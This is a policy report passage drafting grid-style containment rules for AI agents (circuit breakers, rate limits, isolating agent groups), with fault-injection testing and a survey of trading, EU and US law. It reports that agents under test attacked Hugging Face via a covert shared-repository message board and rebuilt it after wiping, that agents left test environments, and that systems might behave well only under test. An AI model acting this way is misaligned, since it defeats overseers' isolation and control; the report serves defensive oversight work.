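Airlock can also keep marking work as affected after someone has fixed it. In one trial, three coding assistants revised a document, and an outdated copy led to three faulty entries on their shared message board. Airlock eventually marked 11 of the 22 entries as affected. It records which texts an agent received, but not whether they influenced the agent's work, so it also marked an agent that had read the outdated text in order to correct it. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a person should be able to declare repaired work clean. Once someone has done so, the operator can readmit the group's work in small portions, as after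 an overload.

### Groups built on the same model

A boundary stops a mistake from passing between groups, but both groups can still make the same mistake separately. If the insurer's two offices use the same language model and it misreads a new policy form, both offices will get the form wrong without exchanging a message.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured how often copies of a model fail together. Models had to infer from the opening moves of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, which of two hint conventions each player was using. The table covers players whose moves gave the models some evidence.

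| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

The more accurate model made about a third as many mistakes, but its copies shared most of those that remained. The researchers express this as an effective number of independent observers:

n = ln(chance that all are wrong) / ln(chance that one is wrong)

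For three copies of Opus 5.5, n is 1.11, so the second and third copies add almost nothing. At the maximum effort setting, the model used 13 times as many tokens, but n was still only 1.10.

Mixing models helps somewhat. With a different Claude model in each position, all three were wrong 7.5 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier figure of about 60 percent for shared wrong answers, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. It also found that more accurate models share more errors, even when different companies built them.

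Two studies measured how strongly AI models' errors correlate, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. On estimation problems, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports 0.69 for two models from different companies and suggests that ambiguous or misleading evidence typically caused shared failures. Separate groups of agents may therefore need separate sources of information as well as different models.

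A planner can choose models that fail together less often. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the answers of 38 models to measure how much structure they shared. They also scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on other tests, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. The score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Similarity in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared failure. Even the most different pairs scored above chance, so choosing models this way reduces common failures but doesn't make the groups independent.

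All of these studies gave models the same questions. Two offices handling different claims would fail at the same time less often, unless both received the same new form or model update.

Shared errors do most harm when one group is meant to catch another's mistakes or take over its work. Beaumaster and Schrater give an example of two judgements, each wrong 20 percent of the time. If a task fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4 percent of the time when the errors are independent and 20 percent when they are fully shared. If either error is enough to make the task fail, sharing them reduces failures from 36 to 20 percent. A boundary between two offices on the same model can still stop a planted falsehood or a malicious instruction from spreading. But if the southern office is also the backup for the northern one, it should run on a different model, and the company should test both on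 the same faulty inputs.

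## Three agent requirements written in the form of a grid standard

A grid requirement states who must act, which failure a scheme has to survive and what counts as surviving it. It also sets the test, the evidence to keep, and the follow-up to a real event or a failed test. The three drafts below do this for a circuit breaker, a staged rate limit and the isolation of a group of agents. The drafts and their numbers are illustrations written for this report, and no standards body has proposed them.

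### What published standards contain so far

AIUC-1, a commercial certification standard for AI agents, comes closest to containing such clauses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) described some of them in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, using the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. One clause calls for rate or transaction limits, and another for an independent test in which an assessor tries to make the agent exceed its authority. myctrl.tools' copy of the testing clause, *Third-party testing of tool calls*, lists the test as mandatory every three months.

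Such a test checks whether an agent does anything it has no permission to do. But Zhan and colleagues point out that a faulty output can spread between agents without any of them exceeding its permissions. A company could therefore pass the test every three months and still have nothing that limits a cascade.

Other drafts cover more basic requirements. NIST, the US standards agency, plans a set of security controls for systems of several agents. As of 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered an outline only for predictive AI. (NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules on identity, access and revoking a compromised agent's credentials. It is an individual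 draft for the body that writes internet standards, and it has no section on breakers, rate limits or isolating groups of agents.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent software should let a company enforce its safety policies, but not what those policies should be. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation (OWASP (2026)). Companies seem to want containment. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that isolation was among the controls companies recommended most often to NIST. But they lack an agreed way to test it.

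### Injecting faults into agent systems

For AI agents, the equivalent of a relay test is fault injection, in which a tester deliberately causes a failure and records what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for testers to wait for them in live systems.

The test software usually sits between the agents and whatever they call, so the agents don't need to be changed. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) placed interceptors at the same points in five agent systems. The interceptors could delay a reply by about 15 seconds, return an error, alter a tool's answer, send a task to the wrong agent or overrule a safety check. *MA-Mesh* (2026) also stops agents abruptly mid-task. In its hardest setting, each agent has an independent chance of each of three kinds of failure. If each chance were 20 percent, about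 half the agents would have at least one failure.

A percentage in such a test is hard to interpret unless the rule states what it is a percentage of. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), each step that uses a tool fails with a set probability between 0 and 0.5. At a probability of 0.2, a task with three such steps has a 49 percent chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten has an 89 percent chance.

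The injector in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also puts a fault into 20 percent of calls by default, then allows up to three recovery attempts with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent. After all three attempts, 10.5 percent of the faults remain, so about 2.1 percent of calls fail for good. A breaker that opens at a 50 percent error rate would stay closed throughout the test, so an auditor would learn nothing about it.

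A rule-writer could base the mix of faults on records of past failures, much as NERC requires planners to consider past events when they choose which islands to study. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix on incidents in 1,774 code repositories for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common way of connecting agents to tools. It also distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults.

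*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each injected fault with the behaviour a tester should expect. If an agent crashes, the coordinating program should reassign its task, and if one agent's error spreads, a boundary should stop it. These are almost pass criteria, but they set no limits, so a system that stopped the error after an hour and 500 faulty outputs would pass.

Fault injection for AI agents is still new. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six earlier benchmarks, of which five inject no faults and one does so only in part. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) saves matching records of a normal run and a faulty one, so an auditor can see where they diverge. It does not yet inject faults into agents' memory, although one false schedule entry kept spreading through memory in the smart-home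 test of Airlock.

### Draft one: a circuit breaker

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Who must act | The company that runs the agents |
| Design disturbance | Any one tool fails for ten minutes. It rejects every call, leaves every call unanswered, or returns wrong answers in the right format |
| Pass criterion, failed calls | Within 60 seconds, all agents together make no more than two calls a minute to the tool. Normal use resumes within 60 seconds of its repair |
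| Pass criterion, wrong answers | A detector stops at least 80 percent of the affected runs and no more than 2 percent of good runs |
| Test | Fault injection in a copy of the system, with the traffic of the quietest and the busiest hour |
| Evidence | The tool's own log of calls, the breaker's settings, and the name of anyone who changed or reset it |
| Event review | Within 30 days of any tool failure longer than five minutes, whether or not the breaker opened |
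| Corrective plan | Within 30 days of a failed test or review, and complete within 90. Until then, agents may not use the tool unsupervised |

Ordinary software can meet the limit on failed calls. The breaker with AWS's example settings, worked through earlier, would pass with 30 seconds to spare. For a tool that never answers, the trigger would be five time-outs in a row. If calls go out every three seconds, the fifth starts after 12 seconds, so the company passes only if each call times out within 48 seconds. The company therefore has to set suitable time-outs, even though the rule doesn't mention them.

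An intermittent fault may never open the breaker. A tool that rejects 40 percent of calls stays below a 50 percent threshold. If callers try each request up to three times, the tool receives 56 percent more calls than usual. A retry budget would handle this better than a lower threshold, which would cut off tools that are still mostly useful.

The criterion for wrong answers is much harder to meet. An auditor can run the test, because the interceptor only has to swap a correct answer for a plausible wrong one, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* does in a separate part. But the detector that Zhang and colleagues trained would narrowly miss both limits, even on tasks they had chosen. Looser limits would let a company pass while more than a fifth of the wrong answers went undetected.

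A company could satisfy the wording of this draft without meeting its purpose. For example, it might put a breaker on the search tool but let its agents write code that calls the same service directly. The auditor should therefore count calls at the service, not at the breaker. The company's software might also behave well only during tests. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tags each false reply with a header, which is a sensible precaution against misuse but could let software recognize the test. An auditor would do better to keep the list of injected faults where the agents can't read it.

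The company's backup arrangements may also fail. AWS warns against recovery measures that work individually but fail when combined, so the auditor should also disable a tool and its substitute at the same time. A live drill can then show whether the copy resembled the real system. The auditor could block one low-stakes tool for ten minutes without notice and read the tool's log.

The draft starts a review when the tool fails. PRC-004 starts one only after a breaker has operated. If the draft copied that trigger, nobody would investigate a breaker that should have opened and didn't.

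### Draft two: a staged rate limit

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Who must act | The operator of a service that agents from several owners share |
| Design disturbance | In the busiest hour of the past year, the service loses 40 percent of its capacity for 30 minutes, and each rejected caller makes three attempts |
| Pass criterion | From 30 seconds after the loss, the service answers 99 percent of protected calls within five seconds. It drops each stage only after the stages before it. Once capacity returns, it readmits all traffic within 30 minutes without tripping a stage again |
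| Test | A load test on a copy every year, and two unannounced live drills a year that drop stages 1 and 2 for ten minutes |
| Evidence | Every published version of the order, waiting times, and calls accepted and rejected at each stage |
| Event review | Within 30 days of any event that trips stage 2 |
| Corrective plan | Within 30 days, and complete within 90. Until then, the operator caps normal traffic at a level that passes the test |

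The schedule in the earlier example would fail this test, because three attempts per call keep the load above the reduced capacity of 6,000 calls per second even after all three stages. If rejecting a call took a twentieth as much work as answering it, instead of the fifth assumed there, shedding two stages would bring the load to 5,600. The operator can therefore pass by reducing the work per rejection, shedding more traffic or holding more spare capacity, and the draft can leave that choice open.

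Replaying a past incident shows whether assuming three attempts is severe enough. In GitHub's outage of August 2026, requests to one service rose roughly tenfold. If rejected callers in the example made ten attempts each, the service would have to drop all three stages even with the rejections that use less capacity, and its load would be 5,750, barely within capacity. A regulator could reasonably ask any service that can't identify its callers to assume ten attempts.

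An operator could cheat by protecting almost no calls, because it would then answer 99 percent of protected calls in any disturbance. The rule therefore has to name a minimum set of calls to protect, such as commands to stop an agent and transactions already in progress. Load tests also tend to use simulated callers that wait after a rejection. Real agents may rephrase the request or try another route, so part of the test traffic should come from copies of real agents.

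The live drills are unannounced because customers who know the date, as they did in GitLab's trials, have time to prepare. A surprise drill shows which owners' software keeps calling after a rejection, so the operator can alert those owners before an emergency.

### Draft three: isolating a group of agents

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Who must act | A company that runs every agent in the system |
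| Design disturbance | 25 percent of the agents in any one group produce faulty outputs, and agents in other groups have already read some of them |
| Pass criterion | From five seconds after the alarm, no agent outside the group takes an irreversible action that relies on a faulty output. At least 80 percent of the tasks that used no faulty output finish. The blocks also bind agents that start later |
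| Test | Fault injection in a copy, with no failure in 59 runs for each group and kind of fault, and one unannounced false alarm a year in the live system |
| Evidence | Group boundaries, permissions, the list of irreversible actions, the record of which agent read which output, and the time of each alarm and block |
| Event review | Within 30 days of every alarm, and of any faulty action that someone finds without one |
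| Corrective plan | Within 30 days, and complete within 90. Until then, a person approves every irreversible action |

The five-second limit comes from the Airlock experiments. It has to be longer than a block takes to arrive and shorter than an agent takes to act on the bad data. In pilot runs, 99 percent of blocking commands arrived within about a third of a second. Under the heavier load of the main runs, that time rose as high as 2.3 seconds for the busiest computer. In the smart-home service, the first wrong command that a block could still prevent came 7.6 seconds after a late alarm. Five seconds leaves a little over two and a half seconds on either side. These figures come from one laboratory system spread over three sites, and a company with faster agents would need a shorter limit.

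Cancelling the actions already in the queue would not be enough. Across Airlock's workflow tests, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable actions when the alarm came, and the other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run.

A larger system probably couldn't meet the limit if it traced the bad data first, since Airlock's logs arrived too late when the researchers scaled it up. But when the alarm arrives, each computer could hold every irreversible action that uses anything from the flagged group, and release the unaffected ones once the trace is complete. Some unaffected payments would wait a minute or two, which the draft allows.

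The 80 percent condition prevents a company from passing by shutting everything down, much as the frequency ceiling does in PRC-006-5. Airlock's full quarantine typically preserved slightly more than 80 percent of healthy work, so the figure looks achievable.

The test requires many runs because agents built on language models don't behave identically each time. If a system lets a bad action through in 5 percent of runs, the chance of 59 clean runs in a row is just under 5 percent, so 59 clean runs give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. A company that has one failure could continue to 93 runs and claim the same confidence if it had no more failures. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent would take about 300 clean runs.

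#### Compliance that would fail in practice

The clock starts at the alarm, which the auditor can raise during the test. This allows auditors to test isolation without an agreed detector, but it also rewards a company whose detector is slow or rarely fires. By the time a late alarm came in Airlock's workflow tests, the faulty data had typically reached five tasks, 48 percent of those it would eventually have reached. Even without limiting detection time, the rule could require the company to report how long each planted fault went unnoticed.

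A company could also shorten its list of irreversible actions. It might leave out refunds because it can ask for the money back, or letters because it can send a correction. The auditor should compare the list with customer complaints.

Undocumented connections between groups are harder to find. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they held shared credentials for a software package repository and used it as a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance was not apparent and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Roughly 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined the attack.

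An auditor could replay the main steps in a copy of a company's system. The auditor would give two groups of agents a place where both can legitimately write, check whether messages cross, wipe the shared place, and start new agents. A review of permissions alone might pass the system, because each agent was entitled to use the repository. For the same reason, the draft extends the blocks to agents that start later.

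An unannounced false alarm is the safest live drill because nobody has to put bad data into a working system. The auditor flags a healthy group of agents and measures how long other agents keep acting on its output. This tests whether the blocks arrive in time. Only a planted fault can test whether the record of who read what is complete.

### Performance criteria or prescribed designs

All three drafts specify what must happen and leave the design to the company, as PRC-006-5 does for planners. If a rule instead required AWS's example settings, an auditor could check a thousand companies by reading their settings files. But agent software changes quickly, so fixed settings would probably go out of date even sooner than a fixed load-shedding schedule does.

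Performance tests cover only the faults that someone injects. They are also expensive for a small company, which may have neither a full copy of its system nor anyone who can build one. For agents, the supplier of the software framework could take the role that planners have under PRC-006-5. The supplier would show by fault injection that a breaker with stated settings passes, and each customer would only have to use those settings. The enforcement points in the OWASP standard could help, because the standard aims for controls that a company can move from one framework to another.

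This division works best for breakers and rate limits. Isolation depends on which groups a company has and what they share, which a supplier can't know. A framework could pass all 59 runs in the supplier's laboratory and then fail at a customer whose groups write to the same folder.

### How often to repeat the tests

NERC allows five years between load-shedding assessments because power stations and lines take years to build. A company may replace its language model several times a year and edit its agents' instructions every week. AWS recommends quarterly exercises, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* call for an independent audit at least every 12 months and after significant changes.

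Testing at fixed intervals isn't enough, because a system can change the day after its test. AIUC lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including a different model version, new instructions or tools, wider permissions, and changes to how agents delegate work. It prefers a targeted assessment where the company can show that the change didn't affect other parts of the system. That seems right, but at least one of the listed changes would happen almost every week.

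Suppose a company has four groups of agents and tests each group 59 times on each of three kinds of fault. A full isolation test takes 708 runs, and repeating it weekly takes almost 37,000 a year. The company could instead do 20 runs after each weekly edit and the full test only after its four model changes a year, for a total of about 3,900. Grid owners have a similar option for relay coordination under PRC-027.

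The short check would find large faults and miss small ones. If an edit raises the chance of a containment failure to 10 percent per run, 20 runs have an 88 percent chance of showing at least one. At 5 percent the chance is 64 percent, and at 1 percent it is 18 percent. So the full tests are still necessary, and any failure in a short check should lead to a full test.

Repeatable faults make the comparison fairer. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) replays the same faults offline, so a company can run them on its old and new models and attribute more of the difference to the model. Companies may also tune their agents to a fixed set of faults, so an auditor should replace part of the set each year.

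The testing burden also depends on where the control sits. A rate limit in the service works the same way whichever model is calling, and a new model affects only how the agents react to rejections. A breaker outside the agents is almost as independent of the model. A control that relies on an agent following its instructions must be retested with every new model. Less retesting is a reason, besides security, to put limits where agents can't change them.

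Two kinds of model change are easy to miss. One is an update by the provider, which may change the model it hosts for many companies. AIUC would have companies record the provider's duty to notify them of changes, and a rule could go further and require either a fixed version or advance notice. The other is a switch to a backup model, which AWS recommends when the main one is unavailable. The backup is therefore likely to be running when something else has already failed. If nobody has tested isolation with it, any weakness in the isolation is a hidden failure of the kind that protection engineers worry about.

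Companies could run most of these tests themselves if outsiders checked a sample. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an assessor reviews a developer's methods and may replicate its tests. If an auditor repeated a random tenth of the test runs each year, the company would have a reason to record the rest honestly. AIUC recommends keeping records of tool calls, their results, the permissions used and any human approvals. It advises against relying on an agent's written reasoning, because that may not match what the model did.

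### Which draft is ready

| Requirement | Trip signal | Design disturbance | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rate limit | Waiting time | Lost capacity, with retries | Ready to specify |
| Circuit breaker, failed calls | Share of calls that fail | Loss of any one tool | Ready to specify |
| Circuit breaker, wrong answers | None agreed | Wrong answers from any one tool | Lacks a trip signal |
| Isolation of a group | An alarm from elsewhere | None agreed | Lacks a design disturbance |

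The staged rate limit is the most advanced of the three requirements. The service measures its own waiting time, the operator can base the test disturbance on its records of past overloads, and a live rehearsal does little harm. Regulators would still have to argue about the numbers, as FERC and the industry did over load shedding, but they could start from measurements.

Half of the circuit breaker draft is also ready, and a rule should include it without waiting for the other half. For wrong answers, the test exists, but no signal is good enough to act on alone. Meanwhile, a rule could require companies to run a detector, have a person review its alarms and report its error rates, which would provide evidence for setting a limit later.

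The 25 percent in the draft isolation requirement is NERC's number, and it doesn't transfer well to agents. A 25 percent shortage of power has much the same effect on frequency whichever power station caused it, but the effect of five faulty agents depends on whether one agent reads their output or fifty do. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, one false notice at the hub of a star network reached every agent, and in the July incident about 58 percent of the agents on the message board joined the attack. A better measure might be the share of agents outside the group that have read a faulty output before the alarm, because that is the spread the blocks have to contain.

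Nobody has published enough incidents to show how large that share usually is. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying incidents and near misses, including how long detection took and which control limited the loss. If companies also recorded how many agents had read the bad output by the time it was detected, a standards body could base the disturbance on past incidents. Until then, a regulator could let each company choose its own figure, provided the company explains its choice and tests against it.

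## Existing law, and who could be bound by agent containment rules

Some automated systems already work under binding limits like the three draft requirements for agents. The closest example is algorithmic trading in the European Union, where programs place orders faster than people can review them and one firm's orders can set off another's. Since January 2018, separate EU regulations have required limits from trading firms and from trading venues (exchanges and similar markets).

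### Kill functions and message limits in trading

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the firms' duties.

| Article | What a trading firm must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Fix its methods for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it |
| 8 | Set limits in advance on what a new algorithm may trade, including the number and value of its orders |
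| 9 | Assess and validate its systems every year and write a report |
| 10 | Test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months |
| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses (the "kill function") |
| 15 | Cap the messages it sends, and disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee re-enables it |
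| 16 | Generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event |

The regulation leaves most of the numbers to the firm. Article 10 is an exception, but it bases the design disturbance on the firm's own records, as the draft rate limit is based on the firm's busiest hour of the past year.

The automatic cut-off in Article 15 is close to the draft circuit breaker. It counts something the firm can measure, acts without a human decision and keeps the system off until a person restarts it. The kill function works only if someone decides to use it. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so they can stop one algorithm and leave the rest running.

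The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) adds limits at the trading venue, which still work if a firm's own controls fail. Article 18 requires venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second. Venues must also be able to suspend a member and cancel its unexecuted orders, according to Better Regulation's copy of the text. Members within their individual limits could still overload the venue together, so Article 11 requires capacity for at least twice the highest message rate of the previous five years.

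EU law defines algorithmic trading by the degree of human involvement, not by the technology used, so its rules on such trading already cover an AI agent that chooses and places orders with little human intervention.

Outsiders know little about how well firms comply, because firms assess themselves and don't publish the reports. One public case comes from Britain, which kept the rules when it left the EU. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. In 2024 British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million. They found that the bank had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order, and that the trader could dismiss a warning without reading all of it. An auditor who checked only whether Citigroup had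 limits and warnings would have missed both faults.

### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems in many industries. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement is useful for agents interrupted partway through a refund or another transaction.

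The duty was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling claims in general, so the insurer's claims agents would probably not need a stop function. Where a stop function is required, Article 14 specifies no trip signal, time limit or design disturbance, although technical standards could add them. Article 14 also relies on a person noticing the problem in time, which operators in Ohio failed to do in 2003 even though they had an hour.

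The EU maintains that its rules already give regulators the tools they need. After agents from several companies left their test environments, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts doubt how far those powers reach. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told her that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate". His criticism has some support in the EU AI Act, which largely exempts testing before a system reaches the market.

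### What newer instruments say about containment

In *United States*, a survey of the new requirements, the lawyer Tam writes that American state laws concentrate on disclosure and audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a breach of its own framework, so a containment measure becomes enforceable if the developer promises it in its framework. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Tam writes that only bills before Congress would require mechanisms to suspend or shut down a dangerous system.

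The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and covers independent checks on the most powerful models. Anthropic later proposed a bill under which a court could halt a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A court order might make a company stop running a dangerous model, but it would come much too late to contain a cascade that lasts minutes.

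The US standards agency NIST issues voluntary guidance. It published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. In October, NIST and two security agencies published practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate agents. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the scope of these practices. Under them, an agent that follows a malicious instruction is doing what someone told it to do, so the event doesn't count as a control incident. A containment rule would work better if it applied regardless of cause, like NERC's requirement that a load-shedding scheme handle any imbalance up to 25 percent.

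Security guidance comes closer to the draft on isolation. Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks and to deploy them in small steps, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a blog post summarising multinational guidance, adds advice to put high-risk agents in separate domains and limit the paths along which failures can cascade. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) makes containment a criterion for judging how well an organisation responds to AI incidents. It warns that misunderstanding an incident can lead an organisation to shut down the whole system unnecessarily, which is equivalent to shedding too much load in a power grid.

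Canada's AI safety institute published guidance on containing AI agents late in 2026. It explains how to restrict agents' access and limit the damage when something goes wrong (Kervin, *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, December 2026). Organisations can adapt it to their own level of risk (University of Toronto, *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*). That flexibility suits voluntary guidance, but an auditor would need a fixed minimum to check against.

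### Liability as an alternative

Some lawmakers would instead punish companies for the harm their agents cause. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, under which companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability if those agents hack, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Italy has introduced prison terms of up to five years for failing to ensure safety and human oversight, or eight if state security is at risk, according to Інше ТВ. Italian courts presume that the AI system caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise.

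Liability gives companies a reason to contain their agents and lets them choose how. It works badly when the victim can't identify the agent's owner, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps remain, especially for model developers. Liability also applies only after someone is harmed, whereas NERC can penalise a utility before any blackout if it has too little load armed for shedding.

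### Who could be the registered entity

NERC's standards bind organisations on a register, which lists each one by function. A local network company must normally register if its peak load exceeds 75 MW. A smaller one that takes part in under-frequency load shedding can register for that role alone, which exempts it from most other standards.

A register for agents could also be organised by function, and the three tiers in Reid and colleagues' Australian report help identify the functions. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share agreed rules. In the third, the open network, no one governs the whole. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the table applies its tiers to the three drafts.

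| Tier | Circuit breaker | Staged rate limit | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The company that runs the agents | The company, on its own shared services | The company, between any of its groups |
| Agreed rules | Each company for its own calls, and the platform for each member | The platform operator | Each company for its own agents, and the platform by suspending a member |
| Open network | Each company for its own calls | Each service for its own traffic | Each company for its own agents, and nobody for the whole |

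#### One organisation

A regulator could order all three mechanisms here. Reid and colleagues describe controls that would support them, including a shutdown signal that passes from a coordinating agent to every agent it started, a limit on how long each agent can run, and caps on the number of sub-agents and their calls. An auditor could stop the coordinating agent and count how many of the agents it started were still running a minute later.

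The register should include developers that test agents as well as companies that use them. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. OpenAI governed all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so a rule for this tier could have bound the company, but only if the rule covered evaluations.

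Many companies use agents that a supplier runs. Reid and colleagues treat the supplier and its customer as jointly deploying one agent, so a rule must divide the duties between them. The supplier can limit calls to its model, while the customer knows which of its records and payments need protection. Contracts can settle some of these duties, and Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists technical controls, audits and liability among the terms to negotiate. But a small customer has little bargaining power. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

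#### Agreed rules

Online marketplaces and freight exchanges have an operator that sets the terms, and a regulator could register that operator much as the EU regulates trading venues. The operator could run the staged rate limit and suspend members whose agents misbehaved. Reid and colleagues also suggest restricting agents to monitored channels and tagging each piece of data with its origin, which would provide part of the record needed for isolation. But the operator can't see inside members' systems, so each member would have to trace the data within its own.

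A company also cannot reverse a payment or contract on its own once another company's agent has accepted it. Reid and colleagues list cancellation periods for large commitments as one possible control, and these would give a block more time to take effect.

Some companies agree to connect their agents directly, without an operator. A law could require their agreement to name an operator before the agents connect. Otherwise, if an alarm went off at one company, each of the others might expect someone else to act.

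#### Open networks

On the open internet, a regulator can still bind the services that agents use, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts there in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents, including 60 duplicate posts from one actor. The site also let anyone edit existing posts without logging in. A regulator could have ordered the operator to limit posts per account and require a login for edits, but companies whose agents read the site would still have had to protect themselves.

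Private individuals also run agents, and registering each person would be impractical. A rule could bind the hosting companies and model providers that those agents use, because these companies can cut off an account. It would not cover an agent that runs on its owner's computer with a freely downloadable model, until that agent called a service with its own limits.

### The case against binding rules now

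In October, an international group of scientists asked for better containment of AI models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want greater oversight. Opponents of making containment rules binding now have four main objections.

Rapid change in AI is a good reason to avoid fixed settings and size thresholds in law, but a weaker reason to avoid a duty to pass a test. The 2017 trading regulations have survived years of change in trading software by leaving the design to firms. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. He wanted adaptable rules for a technology still in its infancy, and he objected that the bill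 singled out models by size regardless of where companies used them. The current US administration largely prefers voluntary safeguards, as Tam notes.

**There are no agreed measurements.** After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found gaps and open questions throughout the monitoring of deployed AI. Reid and colleagues found that tests of several agents together often differ widely from real use, and that companies rarely connected agents by design in mid-2026, so there is little experience to draw on. This objection is convincing for false statements and isolation, but much less so for overload, where a service can measure waiting time directly. Regulators can also proceed in stages, as FERC did when it approved most of the first grid standards in 2007 and left load shedding until 2012.

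**Rules favour large companies.** Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded an AI company, argued against the same California bill in 2024. She thought a compulsory kill switch would discourage programmers from building on open models that someone else could shut down. Her argument applies to a switch that the model's developer controls. Under the draft requirements, the company running the agents controls the switch, so using it doesn't affect others who use the same model. Testing is still a heavier burden for small companies, since a full isolation test might take hundreds of runs. A regulator could reduce that burden by exempting agents that can't make payments or change outside records, or by accepting a supplier's tests for standard breakers.

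**Agents can operate from other countries.** In a 2025 interview, US Vice President JD Vance asked whether China would also pause AI development if the United States did. Containment rules would be much less burdensome than a pause, but agents abroad could still ignore them. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports attacks on Canadian, British and EU institutions that involved AI tools. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to seek international safeguards during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

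Criminals would not obey a containment rule, but a service's rate limit applies to every caller, wherever the caller's owner is. Countries that share a power grid also protect themselves at their own borders, as Morocco did when its relays cut the link to Spain in April 2025.

### The grid's years of voluntary rules

North American utilities relied on voluntary standards from 1968 until 2007, when the first mandatory ones became enforceable. That history gives some support to both sides. The industry had spent decades writing and using the standards that later became law, which is largely why FERC could approve most of NERC's first standards less than two years after Congress acted. Utilities had also learned from earlier blackouts, while companies have run linked agents for only a few years.

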